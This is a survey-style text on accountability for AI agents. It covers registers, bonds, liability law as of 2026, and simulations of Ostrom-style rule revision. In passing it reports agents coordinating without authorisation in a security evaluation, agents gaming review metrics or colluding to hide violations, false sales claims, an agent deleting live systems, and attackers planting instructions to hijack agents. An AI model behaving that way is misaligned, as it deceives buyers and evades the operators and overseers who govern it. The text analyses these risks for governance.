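Leibo and colleagues compare an agent without a valid registration to a medieval outlaw, whom the courts no longer protected. Others would have to refuse to serve the agent or risk sanctions themselves. Companies that provide language models could also require valid credentials before running an agent. An operator could avoid that check by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, but the agent would still need somebody willing to trade with it.

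### Deposits, bonds and insurance

Registration gives a claimant somebody to sue, but that person may have no money. A deposit covers small losses and costs honest sellers little if they get it back when they leave. At 5% interest, tying up 380 euros costs a seller 19 euros a year. Four weeks of probation that reduced a newcomer's profits by 100 euros a week would deter re-entry about as well, but every honest newcomer would lose 400 euros and never get it back.

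Deposits become impractical when a loss is rare but very large. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a loss of 1 million euros. A deposit for the full amount would cost 50,000 euros a year in interest. An insurer covering thousands of such agents could charge about 1,000 euros a year for each, plus its own costs.

But insurance weakens deterrence, because the operator no longer bears the whole loss. Insurers can respond by raising premiums after a claim or making the operator pay part of it. These measures again depend on identifying the operator, since one with a bad record could otherwise apply for cover as a new customer. A surety bond keeps more of the loss with the operator, because the guarantor pays the claimant and then seeks to recover the money from the operator.

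Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business on the owner's behalf. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance. The required amount matters because an agent's owner would have every reason to set it low if given the choice.

### Recording what the operator authorised

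A register can show whom an agent works for without showing what the agent is allowed to do. In the earlier example, a merchant forbids its agent to sell below 50 euros, but the agent offers the goods at 40. Hadfield and Koh note that under conventional agency law, a principal (the party for whom an agent acts) is liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal permitted, and apparent authority is what the principal has led others to reasonably believe it permitted. A buyer with no way of knowing about the limit would have a good argument for holding the merchant to 40 euros, but a public record of the limit would greatly weaken that argument.

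Such a record could list the permitted actions, a spending limit, an expiry date and whether the agent can delegate its authority. If a merchant's agent may spend 1,000 euros and authorizes a second agent to spend 200 on photographs, the record should show that the 200 comes out of the 1,000. Otherwise the two agents could together spend 1,200 euros without either appearing to exceed its limit.

*AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers a delegation from start to finish. The main standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that these standards don't establish who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority. For example, an employee's agent may have the password to the company's purchasing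 system even though nobody at the company allowed it to buy anything.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability in advance to particular roles, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions. People in those roles would then have to answer for a failure even if nobody had identified a single decisive actor. But even a good record may leave out someone who influences the agent. A shopping agent's supplier might steer it towards products that pay a commission, while the record names only the shopper. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with such hidden principals.

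### Operator, developer or agent

The best argument for making the operator pay is that the operator decided to use the agent, set its permissions and keeps the profits. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, a person designed the permissions that made it possible, though people may describe the deletion as the machine's decision. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering can discipline agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. They point especially to client-server architecture, in which a program sends requests to a separate computer that can accept or refuse them. An operator that could have used such limits can't convincingly claim that nobody could control the agent.

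The main objection is that the operator may not have been able to foresee what the agent did. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal regimes make people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor avoid, and that even strict product liability has developed exceptions. This defence gets stronger as the agent's instructions become more general. Leibo and colleagues worry that owners would then keep the profits from unpredictable agents while third parties bore the risk.

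Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal test is whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it happened. A merchant doesn't have to predict the sentence about twenty hours of battery life, only that a sales agent may make false claims. Every published incident also adds to what operators ought to know. This is a good answer for familiar kinds of harm, but a weaker one for harm that nobody has seen before, or when an agent's conduct is harmful only in combination with that of other agents.

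A small merchant can restrict its agent but can't retrain the model. The developer can correct a fault in every copy at once, and Leibo and colleagues note that the underlying models come from a few identifiable companies. This is the strongest case for holding developers liable. The think tank interface cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as a precedent, because it moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

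But a car manufacturer controls much more of the finished product than a model developer does. One company may supply an agent's model, another its additional training and a third its data, before the operator writes the instructions. interface calls this the "many hands" problem. A developer liable for everything would have to pay even when a merchant had ordered its agent to lie. The developer might respond by monitoring all its customers or refusing small ones, but it could do neither with a model that anyone can download.

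Identifiers could help divide the loss. If agents using one model make the same false claim for 900 of 1,000 merchants, despite very different instructions, the fault is probably in the model. If only one merchant's agent makes it, that merchant's instructions are a more likely cause. Dividing losses this way may not require a new body of law. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI disrupts traditional liability rules less than people generally assume.

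Leibo and colleagues propose making some agents answer for themselves. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can assign separately, so an agent could make contracts and be sued without having a vote or any claim to consciousness. Their strongest case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and causes harm years later. Maritime law deals with distant owners by treating the ship itself as the defendant. If the owners don't appear, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or take away its right to operate.

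The main objection is that an agent with few assets can shield its owner. Suppose a merchant's agent is a legal person with 5,000 euros, and the merchant withdraws its profits every evening. If the agent defrauds buyers of 100,000 euros, they can recover at most 5% of that from it. A ship is also valuable and hard to replace, whereas the merchant can start another copy of the software. Hadfield accepts that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance, and suggests that the law could also regulate their relationship with their users, as company law regulates directors. Leibo and colleagues want institutions to consider whether an agent can pay for damage before giving it an independent identity.

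These safeguards reduce the advantage of personhood when the owner is available to sue. Ownerless agents are harder to deal with. The registrar could cancel an agent's registration when its sponsor died or disappeared, but Leibo and colleagues point out that other people might depend on the agent, for instance to settle their disputes. Shutting it down might then do more harm than appointing a guardian to manage its affairs. Limited personhood makes more sense as a fallback for such agents than as the rule for an ordinary merchant's sales agent.

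A register could also record an agent without making it a legal person in the way a company is. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) proposes a certificate of legal identity modelled on a passport, which would not require radical changes to company law. The certificate would help a court identify the agent, but somebody would still have to pay any damages.

### Two proposals for a register

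Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a voluntary register with three tiers:

| Tier | What registration involves | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier | The legal system can recognise the agent |
| Standard | A record of the agent with defined attributes | Legal protections, as an incentive to register |
| Full | A surety bond posted through a smart contract, and an agreed process for disputes | Money to pay claims and a way to decide them |

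A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically. The register would run on a blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation has to control. The dispute process would use a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read. Werbach expects the register to supply the information insurers need, so that insurance and registration each lead to more of the other without a government mandate.

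Voluntary schemes can attract the wrong participants. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that TRUSTe-certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Werbach's bond offers some protection against this, because a dishonest operator expects to lose the money and an honest one doesn't. The basic tier lacks this protection, so buyers shouldn't treat an identifier as a recommendation.

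Blycha and colleagues published a more demanding proposal in November 2026, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It registers AI systems and data as "legal objects", each anchored to at least one identified legal person. Cryptography ties each object to legal instruments that software can evaluate while the agent is running. A clause in these instruments can incorporate the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act.

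For example, an instrument might allow an agent to sign contracts worth up to 5,000 euros. If the agent tried to sign one for 10,000, the system could check the limit before the contract took effect. The responsible person could also revoke the agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch". They want the same records used to settle who owns the data and income an agent produces and who pays for harm.

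AULA would prevent some losses that Werbach's bond could only compensate for. But software can check compliance with a spending limit much more easily than with a law against misleading buyers, so AULA faces all the difficulties of writing rules for machines. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among AULA's limits, and leave empirical testing to future work. They also expect governments to provide an independent register and to act as quickly as companies deploy agents, whereas Werbach's design could start with whoever chose to join.

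### The law at the end of 2026

Article 49 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of most high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Providers register each system as a product, not each running copy. An agent that sells headphones would generally fall outside the requirement. Medsker and Virmani report that the EU's Digital Omnibus package has delayed meaningful enforcement of the Act until 2027–2028, and that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. *AI Identity* adds that the Act classifies risks but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate.

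The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of this gap for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, and Blycha and colleagues note that courts have to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss, such as paying too much for headphones.

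Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of any agentic AI they develop, deploy or integrate. On 8 October 2026, Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) stresses that these were enquiries and that the regulator had found nobody in breach. The ICO acknowledged that current training methods make it technically difficult for models to comply with data protection law.

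The ICO then asked for evidence on agents by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists logging and the question of who counts as the "controller" among the themes of the request. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, so it has the main legal duties. The answers will inform a statutory code. All of this concerns personal data, so it wouldn't help a buyer whose only complaint was a false battery figure.

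Courts have also rejected attempts to blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal dismissed Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (cited by Blycha and colleagues). In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) warns that such laws assume a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, which suits a single chatbot better than several agents that cause harm together.

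Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that escape their operators' control. Victims also need someone to sue, and without a register they may not find anyone. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes one of the bills Congress has been drafting, the AI AGENT Act, which would have the national standards institute identify technical standards for authenticating agents.

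The liability of model developers remains especially unclear. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called in October for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems. On 2 December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps in liability, above all for developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the case may clarify part of this. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and cites incidents including the July intrusion at Hugging Face. But a ruling on a developer's duties during its own tests might not settle its liability when a customer's agent causes harm.

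### What registration costs

Identity binding requires someone to collect personal information, which can leak. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. Identifiers can also help attackers. If leaked records show that an agent makes large payments and regularly visits a particular website, an attacker knows where to plant instructions to hijack the agent.

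One solution is to separate the agent's identifier from the operator's name. AI Frontiers published a proposal in which agents have profiles in a third-party register, and a trading partner can check as much as the transaction requires. A neutral party could keep sensitive details in escrow and release them only through legal process after an agent had caused harm. Optional checks would make small purchases easier, but revoking an agent's registration would cut it off only from partners that chose to check.

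*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system in China in which no business learns who is behind an agent. Only a legally authorised body can obtain the name. This could protect shoppers from companies that want to profile them, but a critic of the government has more to fear from that body than from companies.

People may also be tempted to sell valuable identities. Leibo and colleagues fear a market in which poor people sell their human credentials to AI agents that want to avoid sanctions. They suggest making credentials non-transferable, but someone could still rent out an account by following an agent's instructions.

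Registration can also keep competitors out. Hadfield describes how medieval guilds used membership registers to control entry to a trade and share the resulting wealth with their members and rulers. Large sellers could similarly support a bond requirement that they can easily afford and a new competitor can't. The marketplace could exempt very small sellers from the bond, but it would have to add up all of each operator's accounts, or a large seller could qualify by splitting its business into fifty small ones. If each instance cost 10 euros to register, an operator that started 1,000 short-lived agents for one project would pay 10,000 euros. Registering the operator once and letting it issue identifiers for its own agents would be much cheaper.

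## Making and changing the rules

Someone has to decide how large a seller's bond should be, and someone will want to change it when fraud rises or small sellers start to leave. A marketplace therefore needs rules for making and changing its other rules. The best-known account of such rules comes from research on how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water.

### Ostrom's levels and principles

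Elinor Ostrom, co-author of the institutional grammar, studied communities in countries such as Spain, Switzerland and Japan that manage a commons themselves. Game theory predicted that self-interested users would exhaust a shared resource unless somebody privatised it or took central control. Her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reported that isolated, anonymous participants in laboratory experiments did take too much, but that simply letting them talk to each other reduced the overuse. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world also challenged the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

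Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern day-to-day conduct, such as a quota of 11 fish per boat. Collective-choice rules govern how the group sets and changes the operational rules, for example by a majority vote each month. Constitutional rules determine who can take part in those decisions and how the group chooses its collective-choice rules. When people change a rule at one level, they treat the rules above it as fixed. Lower-level rules are easier to change, so a fishing community can reduce its quota after a bad season without reconsidering who may vote.

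Some of the institutions Ostrom studied lasted and others did not. From the differences, Ostrom derived eight principles:

| | Principle | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends |
| 2 | Rules that fit local conditions | What users take and contribute suits the state of the resource |
| 3 | Collective choice | People affected by the operational rules help to choose and change them |
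| 4 | Monitoring | Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users |
| 5 | Graduated sanctions | Penalties follow a flexible scale |
| 6 | Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply |
| 7 | Freedom to organise | Outside authorities do not challenge the group's control of its institution |
| 8 | Nested institutions | Local institutions operate within larger ones |

### The principles as software

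Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, translated the first six principles into the Event Calculus, a logical language in which events make facts true or false and each fact stays that way until another event changes it. For example, if a gatekeeper admits an agent, the agent is a member until someone excludes it.

For example, agents may vote on how to share a resource. The "head", an agent with special powers, opens a ballot. While the ballot is open, any member that has not already voted has the power to vote. A vote from a non-member has no effect. Agents a and b vote for rationing. The head closes the ballot and has a duty to declare the result that follows from the votes. Once the head does so, rationing replaces the previous method, which served agents in the order they queued.

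Pitt and colleagues encoded operational rules and some collective-choice rules, but no constitutional ones. No agent in their system can vote on who becomes head. They met principle 7 only by excluding outside authorities from the simulation, and they postponed principle 8.

They then tested the principles with 120 simple programs, 100 members and 20 outsiders, that drew on a resource whose rate of regrowth varied. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and each setting had 100 runs. In the first experiment, every member complied, but half of the outsiders stole. With only an allocation method and weak boundary checks, every institution exhausted its resource after about 140 steps. With stronger checks, a fifth of the institutions lasted more than twice as long. When members could also vote on the allocation method, every institution survived to the end.

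The members may have succeeded because they decided more often, rather than because they took part in the decision. They voted at every step, while the outside official who replaced them in the other runs chose a method only every 50 steps. Both used the same process, choosing rationing when the resource ran low, so an official who reviewed the method at every step might have done just as well.

In a harder experiment, half the members sometimes took up to 20% more than their share, and some others took too much by mistake. Voting was no longer enough, and four-fifths of the institutions failed before step 140. Adding monitors that expelled members for a first offence saved most institutions, but it expelled many members that had only made mistakes. Graduated sanctions, which suspended offenders for 5, 10 and then 15 steps before expelling them, prevented every collapse and kept many more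 members. Allowing appeals kept still more members, but a few institutions failed because some deliberate offenders won their appeals and had less reason to change.

Monitoring had a price. Each check on a member used up 50 units of the shared resource. The "high" setting checked 10% of members per step and the "low" setting 1%. Pitt and colleagues measured how much the agents obtained from the resource in total, in thousands of units:

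| Members | No monitoring | Low monitoring | High monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 1,987 | 1,829 | 405 |
| Half take more than their share | 606 | 734 | 1,306 |

Heavy monitoring more than doubled the total when many members cheated, but eliminated most of it when nobody cheated. Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. Their results suggest a narrower conclusion, because the first three principles were enough when every member complied. The best rules depended on the members, so an institution whose members change has to be able to change its rules.

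### Finding out whether the norm or the sanction failed

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* describes a cycle in which software monitors the agents, evaluates their behaviour against the current norms and decides which norms to revise. The evaluation is difficult because agents can cause a bad outcome by ignoring a good norm or by following a bad one.

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, separate these causes with a simulated ring road. A city council wants short journeys and few halted cars, and it fines drivers 100 euros for exceeding 50 kilometres an hour. Software records whether drivers obey the limit, whether the council's objectives are met, how dense the traffic is and whether there is an obstacle. It uses these records to estimate the probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the variables depend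 on one another. The norm has "positive synergy" with the objectives if

P(objectives met | norm obeyed) > P(objectives met | norm violated)

Suppose the council meets its objectives 80% of the time when drivers obey the limit and 50% when they don't. If many drivers are speeding, a higher fine may help. If the figures were reversed, a higher fine would make traffic worse, and the council should change the limit instead.

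The comparison can mislead if something else affects both speed and congestion. In dense traffic, for example, drivers may obey the limit only because they can't go any faster, which makes obedience look like a cause of delays. The network reduces this problem by comparing periods with similar traffic and obstacles, but it can't adjust for anything the software doesn't record, such as rain.

Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that the software choosing a new fine has information on how much each type of driver would pay to speed. In one of their examples, 60% of agents would pay up to 2 units to break a norm, 30% up to 3 units and 10% nothing. A sanction of 1 unit would leave 90% of agents with a reason to break the norm, and a sanction of 4 units would leave none. In the traffic simulator, strategies that used this information found the best sanction faster than those that did not. A 2020 follow-up,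 *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested six strategies and handled several norms at once.

The fine needed to deter a language-model agent from breaking a rule may not be stable, so a marketplace would have to try different fines to estimate how the agent responds. Changing the norm is harder than changing the fine, because there are many more possible norms than amounts. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) use data on agents' behaviour to propose changes to the norm in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*. They tried this with speed limits and safety distances on a simulated motorway.

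### Checking and adopting a change

A rule change that improves traffic may still be unlawful. King's thesis, *Governing Governance*, describes two kinds of constraint on rule-makers. One covers what their rules should contain, as when a human rights charter limits national legislation. The other covers how they can enact rules, as when a bill becomes law only after a parliamentary vote. A rule can satisfy either constraint without satisfying the other. For example, a marketplace committee might follow the correct procedure to introduce instant suspensions even though a higher rule guarantees sellers a hearing.

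King built software to check the content of rules across several levels. One case study covers the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its Data Retention Directive and a set of data retention regulations. When a lower-level rule conflicts with a higher one, the software searches for the smallest additions, deletions or modifications that would remove the conflict, so that the rule stays close to what its designers intended. In the marketplace, the software might restore the hearing and leave the rest of the committee's proposal unchanged.

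Checking whether a rule change followed procedure can be hard, because one change may alter the conditions for the next. Suppose the marketplace needs a two-thirds majority to change a rule. Its members vote to reduce this to half, and on the same day another proposal wins 60% of the vote. The second proposal passes only if the first has already taken effect. King's system uses formal reasoning to decide when such a change is legal.

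Entrenchment means making some rules harder to change than others, as the two-thirds majority does. Ghoroghi treats the degree of entrenchment as a design choice, using a criterion adapted from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Under this criterion, a rule should be entrenched if the worst harm from leaving it open to change exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay. The harm from easy change often falls on people who are absent when the decision is made. In Ghoroghi's example, a tenant's agent can relax a building's temperature limits by up to one degree, but changing the scope of that power requires a more demanding procedure. In the marketplace, sellers might adjust fines by ordinary vote but need buyers' consent to weaken the rule against false listings. Ghoroghi offers the criterion as part of a research agenda and has not tested it.

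### Adjusting enforcement automatically

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) automates and adapts the enforcement of norms, but the norms stay fixed once the system is running. The system logs what agents do, checks for a shift in their behaviour, estimates which agents caused it and intervenes.

To detect a shift, the software keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − μ₀ − δ)

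Here Zₜ is the current measurement, such as the length of a queue, μ₀ is its normal value and δ is an allowance for small fluctuations. Suppose the normal value is 10, the allowance is 1 and the alarm threshold is 5. If the queue grows to 13 and stays there, the total becomes 2, then 4, then 6, and the alarm goes off at the third step.

The software then traces chains of influence from each agent's actions to the event that set off the alarm. A chain with k links has a weight of 0.8ᵏ, so a direct influence counts for more than an indirect one. If one agent has a single one-link chain and another has a single three-link chain, the chains' weights are 0.8 and 0.512, and the agents receive 61% and 39% of the responsibility. The software identifies links by testing whether one series of events helps to predict another. These tests can wrongly link two sellers who only reacted to the same price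 rise.

Agents responsible for breaking a norm first lose some of the reward they learn from. A repeat offender receives a "policy patch", a small program that blocks actions that break the norm. If the software detects signs of collusion, it can also restrict communication between the agents.

The main theoretical result concerns the penalties. Let λ be the penalty per step, H the number of steps it lasts, α the rate of false alarms and g the most that adversaries can gain per step. If λH is greater than g, the theorem limits the long-run share of steps with violations to

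η* = αH / (λH − g)

The theorem assumes that the system loses no more than 20% of its records and receives the rest within three steps. It also assumes that each agent can communicate with only a limited number of others, that agents change their behaviour less and less over time, and that the supervisor can spend more than adversaries can gain.

The stated condition is too weak to be useful. Suppose α is 0.05, H is 25 and g is 1. A total penalty of 1.5 satisfies the condition, but adversaries could gain up to 25 over the same 25 steps, and the formula gives a limit of 250% of steps, which doesn't restrict violations. The proof sketch assumes that violations are unprofitable during the penalty period, which requires the penalty per step to exceed the gain per step. A total penalty of 26 would meet that requirement, and the formula would then limit violations to 5% of steps.

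Alqithami tested the system in 87,480 simulated runs of two games, one about sharing a resource and the other about contributing to a public good. The agents were learning programs, not language models. They committed fewer violations with the system than without it in 96% of the 324 settings. The median reduction was 11.9%, and total rewards hardly changed. When some agents began to misbehave deliberately, the system took a median of 71 steps to raise an alarm.

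The theorem's penalties had almost no effect. In the resource game with 50 agents, the violation rate was 75.4% without the system, 75.4% with penalties alone, 62.7% with patches alone and 62.6% with the full system. The improvement therefore came from the patches, which block actions (regimentation). A fixed program that blocked every forbidden action reduced violations to zero and produced higher total rewards than the adaptive system. The adaptive system also helped less in larger groups. With 500 agents and no deliberate offenders, it reduced violations by only 1.5%.

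### How revision goes wrong

A program that revises rules needs a measure of success, and agents may satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. If the ring road's only objective were to avoid halted cars, drivers could meet it by driving at walking pace. The council would detect this through its other objective, short journeys, but a marketplace can't measure everything buyers care about. Törnberg discusses a similar problem in a proposed journal for AI researchers, where operators earn credits for reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own. Agents could collect credits by writing superficial reviews or approving one another's work. Törnberg suggests having other agents review the reviews, but this helps only if those agents don't behave the same way.

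Automatic adjustment can also make bad conduct seem normal. When Alqithami's detector produces more alarms than its target rate allows, it raises the threshold. This makes sense if the extra alarms are false, but if sellers are breaking the rules more often, it hides some of their violations. An auditor should therefore check a sample of alarms before the threshold rises.

Rules can also change faster than people can review them. If a program adjusted a fine every hour and a person needed half an hour to check each change, reviewing that one fine would take 84 hours a week. Frequent changes leave too little time to learn whether the last one worked. Suppose 5% of listings are false and the marketplace inspects 100 a day. The number of false listings it finds will often vary between three and seven by chance, so a fall from five to three the day after a change is weak evidence that the change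 worked.

People could instead approve a range and let software choose within it, as with the tenant's one-degree allowance. A trial period would be another check. Alqithami proposes running a new configuration alongside the live system for 48 hours and withdrawing it if it slows responses too much or reduces throughput by more than 2%. Those tests would catch a technical fault but not a rule that wrongly suspends small sellers, so the marketplace would also need to track wrongful suspensions during the trial.

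Operators powerful enough to write the rules may not need to break them. If each account has one vote, an operator with 60 of the marketplace's 100 accounts can decide every ballot. Giving each operator one vote prevents this, provided the marketplace can identify who operates each account. Allocating votes in proportion to sales would give control to the largest sellers. None of these arrangements gives buyers a vote. Including them would make it harder for powerful operators to control the rules, whether or not it increased public acceptance.

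An operator might also gain control of an official instead of the vote. In Pitt and colleagues' system, the head appoints the gatekeeper and monitor, declares ballot results, imposes sanctions and decides appeals. Anyone who controlled the head would control almost everything, and the members could not vote the head out. Törnberg suggests making authority depend on performance, with a public record and independent appeals. But he warns that promotion based on past performance can concentrate power among established evaluators, who may favour particular operators.

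Agents can also develop practices that the formal rules don't cover. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation coordinated without authorisation and developed conventions of their own. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) finds a milder gap between practice and formal institutions in OpenClaw, an open ecosystem whose agents discover one another through public registries. Other researchers had already documented norms and specialised roles among agents on OpenClaw's social network. Yet when Ruan looked for 64 institutional functions, public evidence supported at most 19% of them, and there was almost no active governance.

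Informal practice can mislead the people or programs that revise the rules. Suppose sellers quietly agree to stop reporting one another. Reports of false listings fall, and a program that sets the fine based on those reports lowers it. Random inspections would reveal the mistake because they don't depend on the sellers' cooperation.

### Törnberg's principles and Ostrom's

In November 2026, Törnberg proposed seven principles for institutions of autonomous AI agents. They draw on Ostrom, organisational theory and philosophical work on how groups produce reliable knowledge.

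| Törnberg's principle | Closest principle of Ostrom's | Basis for applying it to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that benefit from shared goods contribute to them | Rules that fit local conditions | Simulations with simple programs |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Monitoring and conflict resolution | Simulated appeals, and tests of language models as judges |
| Different functions have different procedures | None | Analogy with human organisations |
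| Judgements are diverse and independent | None | Analogy with human science, and formal models |
| The institution invites criticism and corrects errors | Conflict resolution, in part | Analogy with human science |
| Humans set the purposes and agents choose the methods | None | Argument about legitimate authority |
| The institution learns and adapts its rules | Collective choice and rules that fit local conditions | Simulated traffic, and language-model agents that choose their own norms |

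The two lists differ most over who should be in charge. Ostrom's seventh principle protects a community's control of its institution from outside authorities. Törnberg gives humans authority over the agents' purposes and the risks they may take, so the agents are not a self-governing community in Ostrom's sense. The fishers Ostrom studied also had to live with the consequences of their rules, whereas operators can copy or replace agents at will. Törnberg therefore holds identifiable operators accountable.

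Researchers have tested graduated sanctions on language-model agents, although Törnberg's list does not include them as a separate principle. In the Cournot experiment, an institution that included graduated sanctions reduced collusion, but the notices and advice to firms may have contributed. Collective choice also has some support. Voting on a norm helped groups last longer in Gupta and colleagues' fishing experiment, and groups that wrote their own rules adapted to a changed game in Niranjani and colleagues' study.

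Neither experiment tested whether agents could safely change the constitutional rules that determine who votes. The evidence also does not show that nested institutions work for language-model agents, or that institutions make better decisions by separating functions or using different models as reviewers. These ideas may well be right, but the support for them still comes mainly from what has worked for people.

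Törnberg calls his principles propositions to test and reports no experimental results. He runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that implements five of the principles. His proposed experiments could, for example, compare compulsory with voluntary reviewing by counting how many planted errors the agents catch in manuscripts. Researchers could also measure whether the agents keep to their authorised objectives, but Törnberg points out that such experiments cannot determine whether those objectives are legitimate.

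## What makes people accept these arrangements

An institution is legitimate if it is rightfully entitled to make and enforce rules, and its perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it is. Experiments can measure whether people believe an institution's objectives are legitimate, but they can't determine whether those objectives are. Perceived legitimacy is useful to a marketplace because sellers who see it as legitimate may follow its rules even when nobody is checking.

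### Four kinds of acceptance

When people say that the public "accepts" AI agents, they may mean any of four things. A buyer accepts the presence of seller agents by continuing to shop on a site that has them. The buyer relies on an agent by ordering the headphones without checking the data sheet, and trusts it by expecting it to be honest even when it could profit from lying. The fourth is believing that the marketplace's rules are legitimate, which is a judgement about the institution rather than the agent. A seller that believes this may accept a suspension it thinks is mistaken.

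People may accept an arrangement in practice without believing it is legitimate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, surveyed 1,919 American job seekers. On five-point scales, their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring averaged 2.85. The two were strongly correlated (0.65), but 7.8% doubted its legitimacy and intended to apply anyway. Participation is therefore a poor measure of perceived legitimacy. A marketplace without serious competitors could keep nearly all its sellers even if most of them thought it had no right to judge them.

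Reliance and trust are harder to separate because robot researchers often define trust as willingness to rely on the machine, as *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) points out. But a shopper who doesn't trust an agent may still rely on it because comparing 200 listings would take all evening.

### Undeserved acceptance and unjustified rejection

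Giving a reason can make a decision seem fairer even when the reason is uninformative. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany letters in which an authority refused someone a daycare place, a university place or a transfer between refugee centres. Some letters gave no reason. Others added only that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", which gave the recipient no information about their case. This addition raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale by about 0.3 points for automated decisions and 0.4 for human ones. A marketplace could probably make its suspensions seem fairer in the same way without making better decisions.

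Even real explanations can mislead people. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) found in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that explanations changed how fair people thought an AI system was, and that these perceptions were related to how readily people followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

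People can also reject a sound system. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave 1,710 Americans stories about a man who was denied bail, a lighter sentence or a refund for a camera. Some participants read that a human had decided the case, and others that an algorithm had. Although the stories described both as highly competent, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale.

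Participants may not have believed the description. An exploratory analysis by Chen and colleagues linked the lower ratings more closely to doubts about the decision-maker's accuracy and thoroughness than to a feeling that John had no voice. If that is right, published and independently checked error rates might do more to make people accept an automated judge than a sympathetic manner would.

### Whether robots must follow social norms

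Tomic and colleagues, whose formal model lets robots and people share one institution, say that human society will accept robots only if they can reason about social norms. They give this as a reason for their work but do not test it. A contribution to *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision (RCV2013)* (2014) suggests that the claim is too strong, citing its authors' own research indicating that people may overlook a robot's social mistakes.

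People's reactions seem to depend on which norm is broken. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) describes a card-game experiment that compared insults, cheating and swearing. Insults and cheating left participants with lasting negative feelings, but the swearing amused them. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the program would get less, though they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it.

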